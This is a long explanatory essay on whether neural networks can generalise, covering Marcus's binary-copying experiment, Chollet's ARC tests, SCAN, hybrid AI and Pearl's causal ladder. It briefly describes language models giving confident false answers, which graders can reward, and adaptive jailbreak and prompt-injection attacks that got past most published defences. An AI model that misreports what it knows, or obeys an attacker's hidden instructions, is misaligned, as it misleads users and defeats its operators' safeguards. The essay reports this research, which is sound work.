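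To test this, they compared text networks with DINOv2, an image network. For each of 1,024 captioned images, they counted how many of its ten nearest neighbours in one network were also among its ten nearest in the other. Their text network, with 109 million parameters, scored 0.184, or about 1.8 shared neighbours out of ten on average. The best language model they tried, with 72 billion parameters, scored 0.154. On the same collection of texts, their method matched the performance of next-word prediction with 21.6 million training samples instead of 900 million.

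That is a large gain in efficiency, but the measure is resemblance to an image network, not the ability to predict events, plan or reason. The proof also doesn't cover joint-embedding networks with a learned predictor and actions, which people use as world models and which AMI has set out to build. The paper gives some support to the case for language models, since it accepts that they resemble image networks more closely as they grow. LeCun's case against language models now rests on the physical world, because after the mathematical results of 2026 it would be hard to argue that a system which began by predicting text cannot reason about difficult abstract problems.

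## Generalising beyond the training data

Marcus thought neural networks could interpolate, handling new cases that lie between their training examples, but could not extrapolate to cases outside them. He traced most of his complaints about deep learning to this weakness, including that networks needed so much data, transferred poorly to new tasks and were easy to fool. It was also his main reason for thinking that general AI would need something besides deep learning. The ability he found missing is called out-of-distribution generalisation, which means performing well on cases that differ in kind from the training data.

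### Copying even numbers

Marcus's clearest evidence was his 1997 experiment on copying numbers. Each network had an input unit and an output unit for each digit of a binary number, with a layer of hidden units between them. Marcus trained the networks only on even numbers, such as 2, 4, 8 and 12. They then copied some new even numbers, such as 6 and 14, but failed on all the odd ones. For example, when the input was 1111 (15), the output was 1110 (14).

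The gradient explains the error. Suppose that the last output unit multiplies each hidden unit's value h by a weight, adds up the results and squashes the total into a value y between 0 and 1, as was usual at the time. If the correct value is t, the squared error is (y − t)², and its gradient for any one of these weights is

2(y − t) × y(1 − y) × h

Every even number ends in 0 in binary, so t is 0 throughout training and the gradient becomes 2y²(1 − y)h. Because none of these factors can be negative, training only lowers the weights into the last unit, and that unit's output falls towards 0 whatever the other digits are.

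The last input unit is a problem too, because the weights leading out of it keep their random starting values. The gradient for each of these weights is proportional to the unit's value, which is always 0 in training. When the network is given 15, the unit is 1 for the first time and adds only noise to the hidden layer. The last output stays near 0 while the other three correctly copy their 1s, so the network answers 14.

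Extra hidden units and layers made no difference because the formula applies to every weight into the last unit, however many there are. This is one of the few arguments from the period that hold for networks of any size.

It does not hold for every design, however. The other output units learn to copy because their digits vary in training, but each unit has its own weights, so the last unit does not learn from the others. Tsimenidis mentions the suggestion that this independence is why networks generalise badly, but doubts that a more global way of learning would help. A network that uses the same weights for every digit does solve the problem. Each of its outputs is σ(ax + b), where x is the matching input digit, σ is the squashing function, and a and b are the same for all digits. It can learn to copy from the first three digits alone. With a = 10 and b = −5, for example, it turns 1 into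 0.993 and 0 into 0.007, and it does the same for the last digit, where it has never seen a 1. Convolutional networks, long the standard design for images, share weights in this way. Marcus granted that they could recognise an object wherever it appeared in a picture, but he did not think the approach was a general remedy.

The even binary numbers also fit two rules equally well: "copy the number" and "copy the number but always end with 0". People prefer the first, simpler rule, while Marcus's networks learned the second because of how he had wired them. The experiment therefore proves that some networks learn the wrong rule at any size, but not that all networks must.

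It also does not settle what happens with different training data. Marcus reported that training his networks on odd numbers in another context did not help. A current language model whose prompt shows 12 → 12, 4 → 4 and 8 → 8 will copy 15 correctly, although all the examples are even. But its training text contained many odd numbers and copied strings, so a critic can argue that the model is still interpolating.

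### Local and extreme generalisation

Chollet made a broader version of the argument in May 2017, in *The limitations of deep learning*, a post on The Keras Blog. He wrote that gradient descent requires every step of a network to be smooth, so a network can only learn smooth mappings from inputs to outputs, and only where training examples are densely packed. He called this local generalisation, and contrasted it with extreme generalisation, the human ability to adapt to very different situations with little or no new data. In his example, a network learning to land a rocket on the moon might need millions of trial launches, whereas people can work out the physics and succeed within a few.

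Chollet also predicted that nobody could train a deep learning model to read a product description and produce the source code, even with millions of descriptions paired with finished code. He wrote that more layers and more data would relieve such problems only superficially. In a sequel, *The future of deep learning*, he added that his points applied equally to self-supervised and reinforcement learning.

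The forecast was wrong, as producing code from a description is now the everyday use of tools such as Claude Code and Codex. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, describes these tools as a considerable commercial success in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). One weak point in his argument was that it inferred smooth behaviour from smooth calculations. A language model picks one token at a time and reads back what it has written, so a long answer involves thousands of passes through the network, with a definite choice after each. This process can follow the steps of a program.

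Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, turned to how one should measure intelligence. Skill at a task proves little, he argued, because developers can "buy" it with enough built-in knowledge or training data. He defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. If two systems start with the same knowledge and get the same practice, the more intelligent one is whichever ends up more skilful. Without its weightings, his formula for a given level of skill comes to

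intelligence = generalisation difficulty ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

Generalisation difficulty is how far the test cases differ from what the system practised on. AlphaGo had probably played about 2,000 times as many games as Lee Sedol, so it would score much lower than him on a measure that accounts for practice, even though it beat him.

Chollet offered this as a useful definition, not the only correct one. It differs sharply from the surveys' definition of high-level machine intelligence, which depends on what a machine can do, not how it learned. A system could take over most human work and still be unintelligent by Chollet's measure if it had learned every skill from large amounts of training data.

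### The ARC puzzles

Chollet wrote the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of 1,000 puzzles, to measure this kind of intelligence. He kept 200 of them private. Each puzzle has about three pairs of coloured grids, an input and an output. The test-taker has to find the rule that turns each input into its output and apply it to a new input, getting every cell right. In one puzzle, each row of a 3 × 3 grid has a single grey cell, whose position determines the colour of the whole row in the output. Other puzzles involve completing a symmetrical pattern, sliding a red shape until it touches a blue one, or finding the shape that appears most often.

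The puzzles need no language or schooling, only basic ideas about objects, goals, small numbers and geometry that Chollet took to be innate. Because each puzzle has its own rule, practice on one should not help much with the next. Keeping some puzzles private also guards against developers solving them and building the answers into their programs. In 2019 Chollet thought no existing machine learning technique, including deep learning, could make progress on the test.

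For five years the scores supported his view. A brute-force search through combinations of hand-written operations won a 2020 competition by solving about 20% of the private puzzles. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), GPT-3 scored 0%, and GPT-4o scored 5% four years later. Competitors in 2024 then reached 53.5% with test-time training, which adjusts a network's weights using the examples in each puzzle before it answers. That December, a preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7% at about $26 per puzzle, compared with the roughly $5 that people had charged, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation.

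ARC Prize concluded that putting more computation into GPT-4 could not have produced these results. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper provides good evidence for this, reporting that in March 2026 language models still did poorly on the 2019 puzzles if they answered without reasoning first. Scaling prediction alone did not overcome this limit. But test-time training is clearly deep learning, and so is o3 if reinforcement learning on reasoning counts. ARC Prize described o3 as a network that searches through possible chains of thought, much like the program search Chollet had recommended, though it said this was speculation.

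The foundation has since released two harder tests. ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, has the same format but requires several steps of reasoning, and takes people about five minutes per puzzle instead of 30 seconds. ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, consists of small video games with no instructions, so the player has to work out the controls, the rules and the goal. The score for each level is the ratio of the human number of moves to the AI's, squared, so an AI that takes 100 moves where a person needs 10 gets (10/100)², or 1%.

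The table gives selected scores. Most of the 2026 scores come from ARC Prize's *Results*. The scores for the released version of o3, which was not the model ARC Prize had tested in December, come from a forum post, *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*. The Opus 4.5 score comes from ARC Prize's review of the 2025 competition.

| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | ARC-AGI-3, adapted setup |
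|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | GPT-3 | 0% | – | – | – |
| 2024 | GPT-4o | 5% | – | – | – |
| December 2024 | o3 preview | 75.7–87.5% | – | – | – |
| Spring 2025 | o3 as released | 41–53% | 3% at most | – | – |
| Late 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | – | 37.6% | – | – |
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | – | – | 0.5% | – |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% | – |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 98.5% | 95.0% | 62.7% | 99.9% |
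| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 98.5% | 95.8% | 70.3% | 100% |

The 70.3% is ARC Prize's figure, which Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. In the standard setup, a model loses its reasoning after every move and keeps only the notes in its visible reply. The adapted setup uses OpenAI's software to preserve the reasoning and condense long histories. OpenAI argued for the adapted setup in *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores*. ARC Prize replied that a common setup keeps comparisons fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

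The choice of setup greatly affects the score. With its reasoning effort set to "none", GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% in the adapted setup, well above its best score in the standard one. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including The Next Web's own, had compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6's 7.8% even though the two scores came from different setups. Comparisons with the launch scores should use the standard setup, where the best score rose from 0.5% to 70.3% in eight months. The adapted setup seems fairer for judging whether a machine can learn a new game as people do, because the human players could also remember what they had been thinking.

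ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer moves than machines. It reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra, in the adapted setup, used fewer moves than the typical successful player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. This does not make Astra more intelligent than people by Chollet's definition. The number of moves measures only the experience gained inside the game, whereas his formula also includes what the player brought to it, which for Astra was a vast amount of training. ARC Prize does not call Astra a general intelligence, and notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life.

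### Generalisation or practice

ARC Prize itself doubts that high scores on its first two tests show generalisation. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper explains how a developer could get high scores without it. A model invents puzzles like ARC's and solves them, a program checks the answers, and the developer trains the model on the reasoning that worked. After millions of such puzzles, little in the private test set would be new to the model. ARC Prize believes that something like this has happened, deliberately or not.

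Its evidence is a line of reasoning in which Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think matched green to the number 3 and magenta to 6. ARC uses those codes, but the prompt had not explained them or mentioned ARC. The model's training data evidently included ARC material. This does not show that the model was trained on millions of puzzles, because it could have learned the codes from the public ones, which have been online since 2019.

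Another way to investigate is to see whether a model that solves a puzzle can use the rule in other ways. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, gave five models from the generation before GPT-6 five further tasks for each puzzle:

- write the rule as a program
- tell valid examples from faulty ones
- make up a new example
- repair a faulty example
- work back from an output to a possible input

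On ARC's 400 public training puzzles, the models produced the right grid 63% to 89% of the time, but passed all five further tasks on only 21% to 58% of puzzles. On 50 puzzles the team wrote for the study, the models passed all five on 1% to 8%.

Some of the drop comes from requiring a model to pass all five tasks. A model that passes each task 80% of the time would pass all five only 0.8⁵, or 33%, of the time if the results were independent. There is also no human score for comparison, because the team checked only that one of its own members could produce the right grid for each new puzzle. Most of the models ran at low reasoning effort. It is harder to explain away Beger and colleagues' finding that models often contradicted a rule they had already written correctly as a program. This suggests that the models had separate methods for producing the grid and writing the program, rather than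 a single understanding of the rule that they used for both.

ARC Prize designed its third test to make practice less useful. It kept 110 of the 135 games private and made these different in kind from the public ones. Outsiders cannot rule out that OpenAI trained GPT-6 on similar invented games, because the company does not publish its training data. But such training would have had to teach the model to discover the rules and goals of games it had never seen, which is close to the ability that critics said networks lacked.

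Marcus now makes a much weaker claim than the one from 2018. In *OpenAI’s amazing — but vastly oversold — new model Astra*, written in August 2026 before the model's release, he called its mathematics very impressive but a special case, because software can check a proof and generate any number of correct examples to train on. Nobody can check a military strategy that way or simulate the open-ended world. *ARC-AGI-3* similarly argues that models can learn to reason wherever they have enough background knowledge and an exact measure of success. On this view, networks can go well beyond their examples in some fields, and the limit would shift if researchers found ways to check answers in others.

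### What lies outside a vast training set

Defenders of scaling can also accept that networks only interpolate but argue that this hardly matters, because if a model's training data includes most of what people have written, few tasks will fall outside it. Tsimenidis had made the same observation as a criticism, writing that networks perform impressively only after training on almost every possible input and its output.

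Models cannot succeed by literally interpolating between training examples. A 10 × 10 grid in ten colours has 10¹⁰⁰ possible states, far more than any training set could hold, and there are also too many possible paragraphs of text. A model that handles new grids must have learned something that many grids have in common, such as a rule about symmetry. One could call this interpolation between rules, but the word would then cover much of what critics meant by extrapolation, such as the task in Marcus's experiment, where the odd numbers followed the same rule as the even ones.

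It is more useful to measure how fast performance falls as tasks get further from the training data. A developer could do this by training two models that differ only in whether their data include a certain kind of material, such as ARC-like puzzles. ARC Prize had no such comparison for OpenAI's o3 preview in 2024. OpenAI had trained the model on 75% of the public training puzzles, and ARC Prize had not tested a version trained without them. A developer could also find the training example closest to each test question and check whether the model does better when the match is closer. Outsiders can't run either test on the leading models, but they can write new puzzles after a model is finished, as Beger's team did.

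Open problems in mathematics are another test, because no training text contains the answer. According to Marcus, OpenAI announced that Astra had proved ten open conjectures. He quotes the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who asked how many others OpenAI had tried, since ten successes out of ten would mean far more than ten out of thousands. Davis's question is about the model's reliability, but even one proof of an open conjecture rules out simple retrieval. It is harder to say how far the proof departs from methods in the training data.

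### Small changes to the input

Networks can also fail on inputs that are almost identical to ones they handle well. Marcus credits Szegedy and colleagues with first pointing this out in 2013. An attacker can alter a photograph so slightly that a person sees no difference, yet the network misclassifies it. *The limitations of deep learning* shows a panda that a network labels a gibbon. By 2017 researchers had caused similar errors with physical objects, including a 3D-printed turtle that a network classified as a rifle and lightly defaced stop signs that a network classified as speed limit signs.

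Training uses gradients to adjust the network's weights and reduce its error. The attacker instead keeps the weights fixed and uses gradients to adjust the picture's pixels, raising the score of a wrong category. Tiny changes to many pixels can add up to a large change in the score. Suppose a category's score is a sum of 150,000 pixel values between 0 and 1, each multiplied by a weight with an average size of 0.01. Moving every pixel by 0.01, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative, raises the score by 150,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 15. Real networks often behave much like such a sum when the changes are this small.

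Jia and Liang found a similar weakness in language models in 2017. They used a test in which a model answers questions from a passage, and added a misleading sentence to each passage. For example, they followed a paragraph about the quarterback John Elway and Super Bowl XXXIII with an invented sentence about a quarterback called Jeff Dean in "Champ Bowl XXXIV". Marcus reports that the mean accuracy of sixteen models fell from 75% to 36%.

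Marcus treated both weaknesses as failures to extrapolate. That is reasonable for the misleading sentences, which were unlike anything in the models' training passages. It fits the images less well, because the altered panda is closer to the original photograph than any other picture of a panda is. More photographs would not obviously help, because the problem was not a lack of similar images.

Scale has only slowly improved networks' resistance to attacks designed to fool them. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) trained networks to resist such attacks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories. Ordinary networks classify nearly all the unaltered pictures correctly, but the best accuracy under attack was 74%, and the trend suggested it would level off near 90%. In *The Attacker Moves Second*,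 Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defences for language models against prompts that make a model break its rules or obey an attacker's hidden instructions. Most of the defences had been reported to stop almost all attacks, but attacks tailored to each defence got past most of them over 90% of the time.

### Confident false answers

Language models also give false answers to ordinary questions, in the same confident tone as true ones. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of questions a model answered wrongly, rather than declined, among those it did not answer correctly. If a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 24 wrong and declines to answer 16, its rate is 24/40, or 60%.

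*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (Artificial Analysis, November 2026) reported a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 but still guesses more often than not when it does not know a fact. Marcus was right when he wrote in August that its success in mathematics did not mean it would stop making things up. Another Artificial Analysis post from that autumn, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...*, gave rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

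One likely cause is how developers score answers in training and testing. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer or no answer earns nothing, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, so guessing always scores better on average than not answering. If a wrong answer loses a point, the same guess averages 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 points, so declining to answer is better.

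The range from 4% to 59% suggests that the rate of false answers depends heavily on choices like this and is not a fixed property of large networks. A low rate does not mean that a model can answer more questions correctly, because it may only decline more often. The rate also does not show how many of the declined questions the model could have answered correctly.

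## Symbols, structure and hybrid systems

Someone who learns a new verb, such as "to dax", immediately understands "dax twice" and "sing and dax". This ability to understand new combinations of familiar parts is called compositional generalisation. Since the 1980s, critics of neural networks have argued that it depends on symbols and rules. Many of them concluded that AI would need hybrid systems, which combine a neural network with symbols and rules that people have written.

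### The systematicity argument

The best-known version of the argument dates from 1988 and is about the human mind. Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, attacked the theory that thinking works like a neural network. Their argument has four steps:

1. Thought is systematic. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John.
2. Symbol systems explain this. Both thoughts consist of the same parts in a different order, and each part keeps its meaning.
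3. Networks do not explain it. A network can have a unit that stands for the first thought and no unit for the second.
4. So the mind is not a network at the level of thought, though a network might be the hardware on which a symbol system runs.

Fodor and Pylyshyn compared a mind without systematicity to a phrase book. A tourist can memorise how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Native speakers never have gaps like that. Fodor and Pylyshyn answered the reply that one could build networks with units for both thoughts by arguing that this would stipulate the pattern without explaining it. They said something would have to ensure that nature built only such networks, and the only mechanism they knew of was a symbol system.

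Their claim about networks applies to a design in which one unit stands for a whole thought. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, objected that researchers had already tried many ways of building structured representations into networks. The later transformer represents each word separately and uses the same weights at every position, so "John" starts out as the same list of numbers in "John loves the girl" and "the girl loves John". Symbols do not guarantee systematicity either. A program whose grammar allowed "the girl" only after the verb would have the kind of gap that Fodor and Pylyshyn thought impossible in a mind.

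The argument is also hard to refute by counterexample, because if a network turns out to be systematic, a defender of symbols can say that it must be running a symbol system. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) lists several networks that people had proposed as counterexamples, and notes that it was generally unclear whether they were.

### The SCAN experiments

Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tested the argument in *Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) using SCAN, a small language they wrote with 13 words and 20,910 possible commands. A network has to translate each command into a sequence of actions. For example, "jump opposite left and walk thrice" becomes LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK, because "opposite left" means turning left twice before acting. They tried 180 recurrent network designs, and the table shows the best score on each test.

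| Test commands | Training commands | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| A random 20% of all commands | The other 80% | 99.8% |
| Those that need 24 to 48 actions | All those that need up to 22 | 20.8% |
| "Turn left" in combinations | "Turn left" alone, and all commands without it | 90.3% |
| "Jump" in combinations | "Jump" alone, and all commands without it | 1.2% |

A network trained on a random 4% of the commands got about 93% of the rest right. But a network trained on "walk twice", "run twice" and "jump" could not handle "jump twice".

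The networks handled "turn left" better than "jump" because the action LTURN also occurs in many other commands, such as "walk left", whereas JUMP had only appeared by itself. Lake and Baroni measured how similar one network's internal representations of different commands were, on a scale where 1 means they point in the same direction. "Run" scored 0.73 with "look", but "jump" scored no more than 0.15 with any other command. The network had not learned that jumping was the same sort of action as running. Even with "turn left" it made odd errors, translating "jump right and turn left twice" correctly but not "jump right and turn left".

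Lake and Baroni acknowledged that a network might have too little evidence that "jump" was an ordinary verb, so they added some commands combining "jump" with other words to the training data. The score rose to 38% with 8 of these commands and 88% with 32. The networks could learn the pattern, but from many examples rather than from a rule such as "to translate *x* twice, translate *x* and repeat it".

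The experiments gave little information about the effect of scale. The networks had one or two layers of at most 400 units. Within that range, larger size did not help with long commands, and the best network on those had a single layer of 50 units. But all the networks were far smaller than GPT-3. They were also trained only on SCAN, so they lacked the knowledge of language that a person already has when hearing "jump twice".

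*Jump to better conclusions* (2018) objected that SCAN does not necessarily measure strong generalisation. But *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018) tested networks on new combinations of words they already knew well, such as "jump around right", and confirmed the original conclusion. According to *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), convolutional networks did better than recurrent ones, but their errors were unsystematic, which suggests that they had not fully learned any of the rules.

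### Remedies proposed before GPT-3

Several proposals added structure to networks while staying within deep learning. In 2018 Peter Battaglia and colleagues, mostly at DeepMind, promoted graph networks, which represent a scene as objects joined by relations and are trained entirely by gradient descent. One small network computes the effect of each relation, and another updates each object. Because each network uses the same weights wherever it is applied, what the system learns from five balls joined by springs can carry over to ten.

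In neural program induction, a network chooses and combines small functions. For SCAN, Lake and Baroni suggested a function for each modifier. The one for "twice" would repeat its input, and the network would only have to learn when to use it. They preferred functions the system learned for itself but also considered functions written by hand, which would make the system a hybrid.

Other researchers combined neural networks with logic. *AI Reasoning Systems* (Cheng, 2018) reviews this work, much of which builds on inductive logic programming. A program receives facts and examples of true and false statements, then searches for rules that imply all the true statements and none of the false ones. From a family tree, it might learn that *x* is a grandparent of *z* if *x* is a parent of some *y* who is a parent of *z*. The rule also applies to families outside the examples, but a single wrong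 fact can make the search fail. Differentiable versions are less sensitive to such errors because they give each candidate rule a weight and adjust the weights by gradient descent.

Marcus made the broadest proposal in *The Next Decade in AI* (2020), published in February, three months before GPT-3. He called for symbols, a large store of knowledge, methods of reasoning, and explicit models of people, objects and events. He used "symbol manipulation" to mean operations on variables. The rule *y* = *x* + 2, for example, works for every number, including numbers nobody has tried, whereas a network he cited could add up 1s to a total of six but not seven. His evidence also included SCAN and his own experiment on copying numbers.

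He also predicted that within a few years people would wonder why deep learning had done without symbols for so long, and that AI systems without detailed internal models of the world would "forever resemble GPT-2". Today's systems are far more capable than GPT-2, so the second prediction has failed unless they have learned such models themselves.

### How AlphaGo combines a network with symbols

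Marcus pointed out that several successful systems were hybrids already, including Google Search and AlphaGo. van Harmelen and ten Teije (2019), in *A Boxology of Design Patterns for Hybrid Learning and Reasoning Systems*, sorted more than 50 papers by how they joined learning to reasoning. AlphaGo belongs to a simple type, in which networks supply judgements to a classical search program. It chooses a move as follows:

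1. The search program builds a tree of future positions, using the rules of Go to work out which moves are legal.
2. One network gives each legal move a probability, which steers the search towards the promising ones.
3. When the search reaches a new position, a second network estimates the chance of winning from there. The program averages this estimate with the result of a quick simulated game.
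4. The program adds the result to a running average for every move that led to the position. If a move has led to results of 0.6 and 0.4, its average is 0.5.
5. After many thousands of repetitions, the program plays the move it has explored most often.

The search tree, the rules and the averages are symbolic. The networks estimate which positions are good, which nobody could write down how to do. Marcus notes that the networks play worse without the search.

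### SCAN after GPT-3

Size alone did not solve SCAN. In 2022, a version of GPT-3 that could write code was given 14 worked examples in its prompt and got 16.7% of the long commands right. The best of the small networks of 2017 had scored 20.8%, though it had trained on nearly 17,000 commands. Using chain-of-thought examples, so that the model wrote out intermediate steps, made no difference.

In *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Zhou, Schärli and colleagues then raised the same model's score to 99.7% without changing its weights, by adding eight examples of how to break a command into parts. *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models* (2022) illustrates this with "look around right thrice and walk twice", which becomes "look right", "look around right", "look around right thrice" and "walk twice". The model translates these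 in order, and each answer goes into the prompt for the next, so every step is small.

This showed that a language model could apply rules to commands much longer than its examples. *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024), a review, concluded from such results that training on next-word prediction can produce compositional ability, at least in some cases. But Zhou and colleagues had chosen examples that covered the meaning of every SCAN command, and had shown the model how to break the problem into parts. This was easier than the task given to the networks of 2017, which had to discover the rules themselves.

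A different kind of training overcame the "jump" problem. Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, trained an ordinary transformer on 100,000 small puzzles. Each puzzle had its own invented language, and the network had to interpret new commands from a few examples. Because the words and rules kept changing, the network could not rely on memorising them. On one language it had not seen, its answers followed the rules 82% of the time, compared with 81% for 25 people.

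For SCAN, they kept shuffling the meanings of the words during training. The network's error rate on "jump" fell to 0.22%, from 99% for the same kind of transformer with standard training, but it got every long command wrong. On COGS, a later test that asks for the logical form of English sentences, the network had an error rate under 1% with new words but failed completely on new and more complex sentence structures.

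The network for the invented languages had only 1.4 million parameters and no symbolic parts, so the remedy for "jump" was still deep learning, although critics were right that standard training would not produce this ability. Lake and Baroni say the method works when a new puzzle resembles the ones the network has practised, but does not extend automatically to other kinds of generalisation.

### Recent tests of composition

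Tests from 2026 still find weaknesses, though it is often unclear whether composition is the cause. *KnowledgeBerg* (Zhang and Meng, 2026) contains 4,800 multiple-choice questions that require a model to recall a complete set of facts and then combine parts of it. A question might ask, for example, how many landlocked members of the European Union use the euro. Open-source models got 16% to 44% right. But when asked only to list the members of a set, the same models scored at most 37 out of 100 on a measure of completeness and accuracy, so many of their wrong answers may have come from missing knowledge.

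*The Riddle Riddle* (2026) argues that language models match patterns more than they reason flexibly. Part of its evidence is the SCAN result of 2017, which came from small recurrent networks and is a poor guide to current models. Better evidence is that models trained on "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A", which looks much like the gaps Fodor and Pylyshyn expected. But this failure concerns facts learned in training. A model can usually work out the reverse if "A is B" is in the prompt.

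The leading models do much better on ARC-AGI-2, where many puzzles combine several rules. Scale is probably part of the reason. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) summarises research in which larger models and more data led to success on unseen combinations if the training examples covered enough of the possibilities. It also describes research in which wide coverage was not always enough.

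### Whether tool use counts as hybrid AI

Marcus and others now see the forecast of hybrid AI as vindicated, and their best examples come from mathematics. In 2024 DeepMind's AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. It pairs a language model with a hand-written program that derives facts about a diagram by fixed rules. Suppose the task is to prove that a triangle with equal sides AB and AC also has equal angles at B and C. If the program can't find a proof, the language model adds a new point, D, halfway between B and C. The program can then show that triangles ABD and ACD have the same three side lengths, so the angles at B and C are equal. The program solved 14 of the 30 problems without the language model.

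AlphaProof, also from DeepMind, writes proofs in Lean, a formal language with a checker that accepts a step only if it follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The network learned by reinforcement from proofs that the checker accepted. Marcus and those who share his view also count chatbots that write and run code as hybrids. All of these systems fit the usual definition, and developers have come to value symbolic tools much as Marcus predicted.

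Opponents reply that the network writes the symbols itself and uses the checker as a tool, just as a mathematician can use a calculator without being a hybrid. The comparison fits a chatbot that runs code better than it fits AlphaGeometry. The chatbot learned the programming language from text, generates the code and controls when it runs, and the software that executes the code contains no knowledge of the problem. AlphaGeometry resembles the hybrids of the 2010s, because people wrote its rules of geometry and decided how its two parts would work together.

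The opponents' best evidence is the 2025 olympiad. An experimental OpenAI model and a version of Google's Gemini each scored 35 points out of 42, enough for a gold medal. They wrote their proofs in plain language within the contest's time limit and used no proof checker. A year earlier, AlphaProof and a newer AlphaGeometry had together reached silver-medal level, but people had to translate the problems into formal language first, and some solutions took up to three days. The 2025 results show that models can find proofs at this level without a proof checker, though one may have helped in training, about which neither company published much.

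Marcus's side has to concede that these models did what he thought would need added symbolic machinery. It could still invoke the exception allowed in 1988 and say that the networks have learned to run a symbol system. Marcus included networks that implement symbol manipulation among the possibilities he listed in 2020. If that is so, he was right that reasoning requires symbol manipulation but wrong that engineers had to build it in. But if success with tools counts as hybrid AI and success without them counts as hidden symbol manipulation, no result could count against the forecast.

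Size alone did not produce these results, however, and exact software does some things better than any network. Zhou and colleagues also asked GPT-3 to join the last letters of a list of words. With their method it was right 94% of the time for 4 words but only 74% for 12, mostly because it dropped or added a letter. Newer models make far fewer errors, but even a small chance of error at each step adds up over a long task. If a model averages one error per 1,000 steps and doesn't catch its own errors, its chance of completing 1,000 steps without a mistake is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. A few lines of code can join the last letters of a million words without dropping one, so it makes sense to have a model write code for such tasks.

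## Causal reasoning

Most forecasts of limits were judgements about what networks would fail to learn, but the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who won the Turing Award partly for his calculus of causal reasoning, thought he could prove his forecast. In January 2018, Marcus complained that deep learning could not tell causation from correlation. The same month, Pearl (2018) argued in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* that no quantity of data would fix this. He said that systems that learn only from data could not work out the effects of new actions or what would have happened otherwise, so they needed a model of cause and effect to reach human-level intelligence. Later that year, Pearl and the science writer Dana Mackenzie made the same case for general readers in *The Book of Why*.

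### The ladder of causation

Pearl sorts questions into three levels, which the book calls the ladder of causation.

| Level | Notation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing | P(y given x) | How many of the patients who take this drug survive? |
| Doing | P(y given do(x)) | How many would survive if everyone had to take it? |
| Imagining | P(y_x given x′, y′) | Would this patient, who did not take it and died, have survived with it? |

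do(x) means that someone sets X to the value x from outside, rather than observing that X has that value. In the last row, x′ and y′ are the values that actually occurred, and y_x is the outcome that would have occurred if X had been x.

Observational data can suggest the opposite of what an intervention would show. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) gives an invented example in which 74% of patients who take a drug survive, compared with 32% of those who do not. Yet only 25% would survive if everyone took it, and 40% if nobody did. The drug is deadly except to people with a natural resistance to the disease. Doctors mostly give it to patients with high blood pressure, and in this population only resistant people have high blood pressure.

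Pearl's standard example of imagining is a firing squad. A captain gives a signal, two soldiers fire, and either shot would kill the prisoner. The question is whether the prisoner would be alive if the first soldier had held his fire. The prisoner would still be dead, because his death shows that the captain gave the signal, which means the second soldier also fired. Answering the question requires using what happened to work out the hidden facts, then replaying events with one thing changed.

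### What observation leaves open

Suppose two houses each have two lamps, X and Y, that are always both on (1) or both off (0), and are on half the time. In the first house, a sensor turns Y on whenever X is on, so X causes Y. In the second, a hidden timer controls both lamps.

| | Sensor | Timer |
|---|---|---|
| Both lamps on | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Both lamps off | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| P(Y = 1 given X = 1) | 1 | 1 |
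| P(Y = 1 given do(X = 1)) | 1 | 1/2 |

Someone watching from the street sees the same thing at both houses, no matter how many nights they watch. The difference appears only when a person goes in and switches on the first lamp by hand. The second lamp then always comes on in the house with the sensor, but in the house with the timer it is on only half the time, when the timer has lit it.

Pearl stated in 2018 that answering questions at one level requires information from that level or a higher one. Bareinboim and his colleagues proved a general version, the causal hierarchy theorem, in a report that first appeared two months after GPT-3. They showed that for almost every system of causes and effects, even perfect information at one level leaves some questions at the next level open. A system picked at random has zero probability of being an exception, and there are no exceptions for the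 step from seeing to doing.

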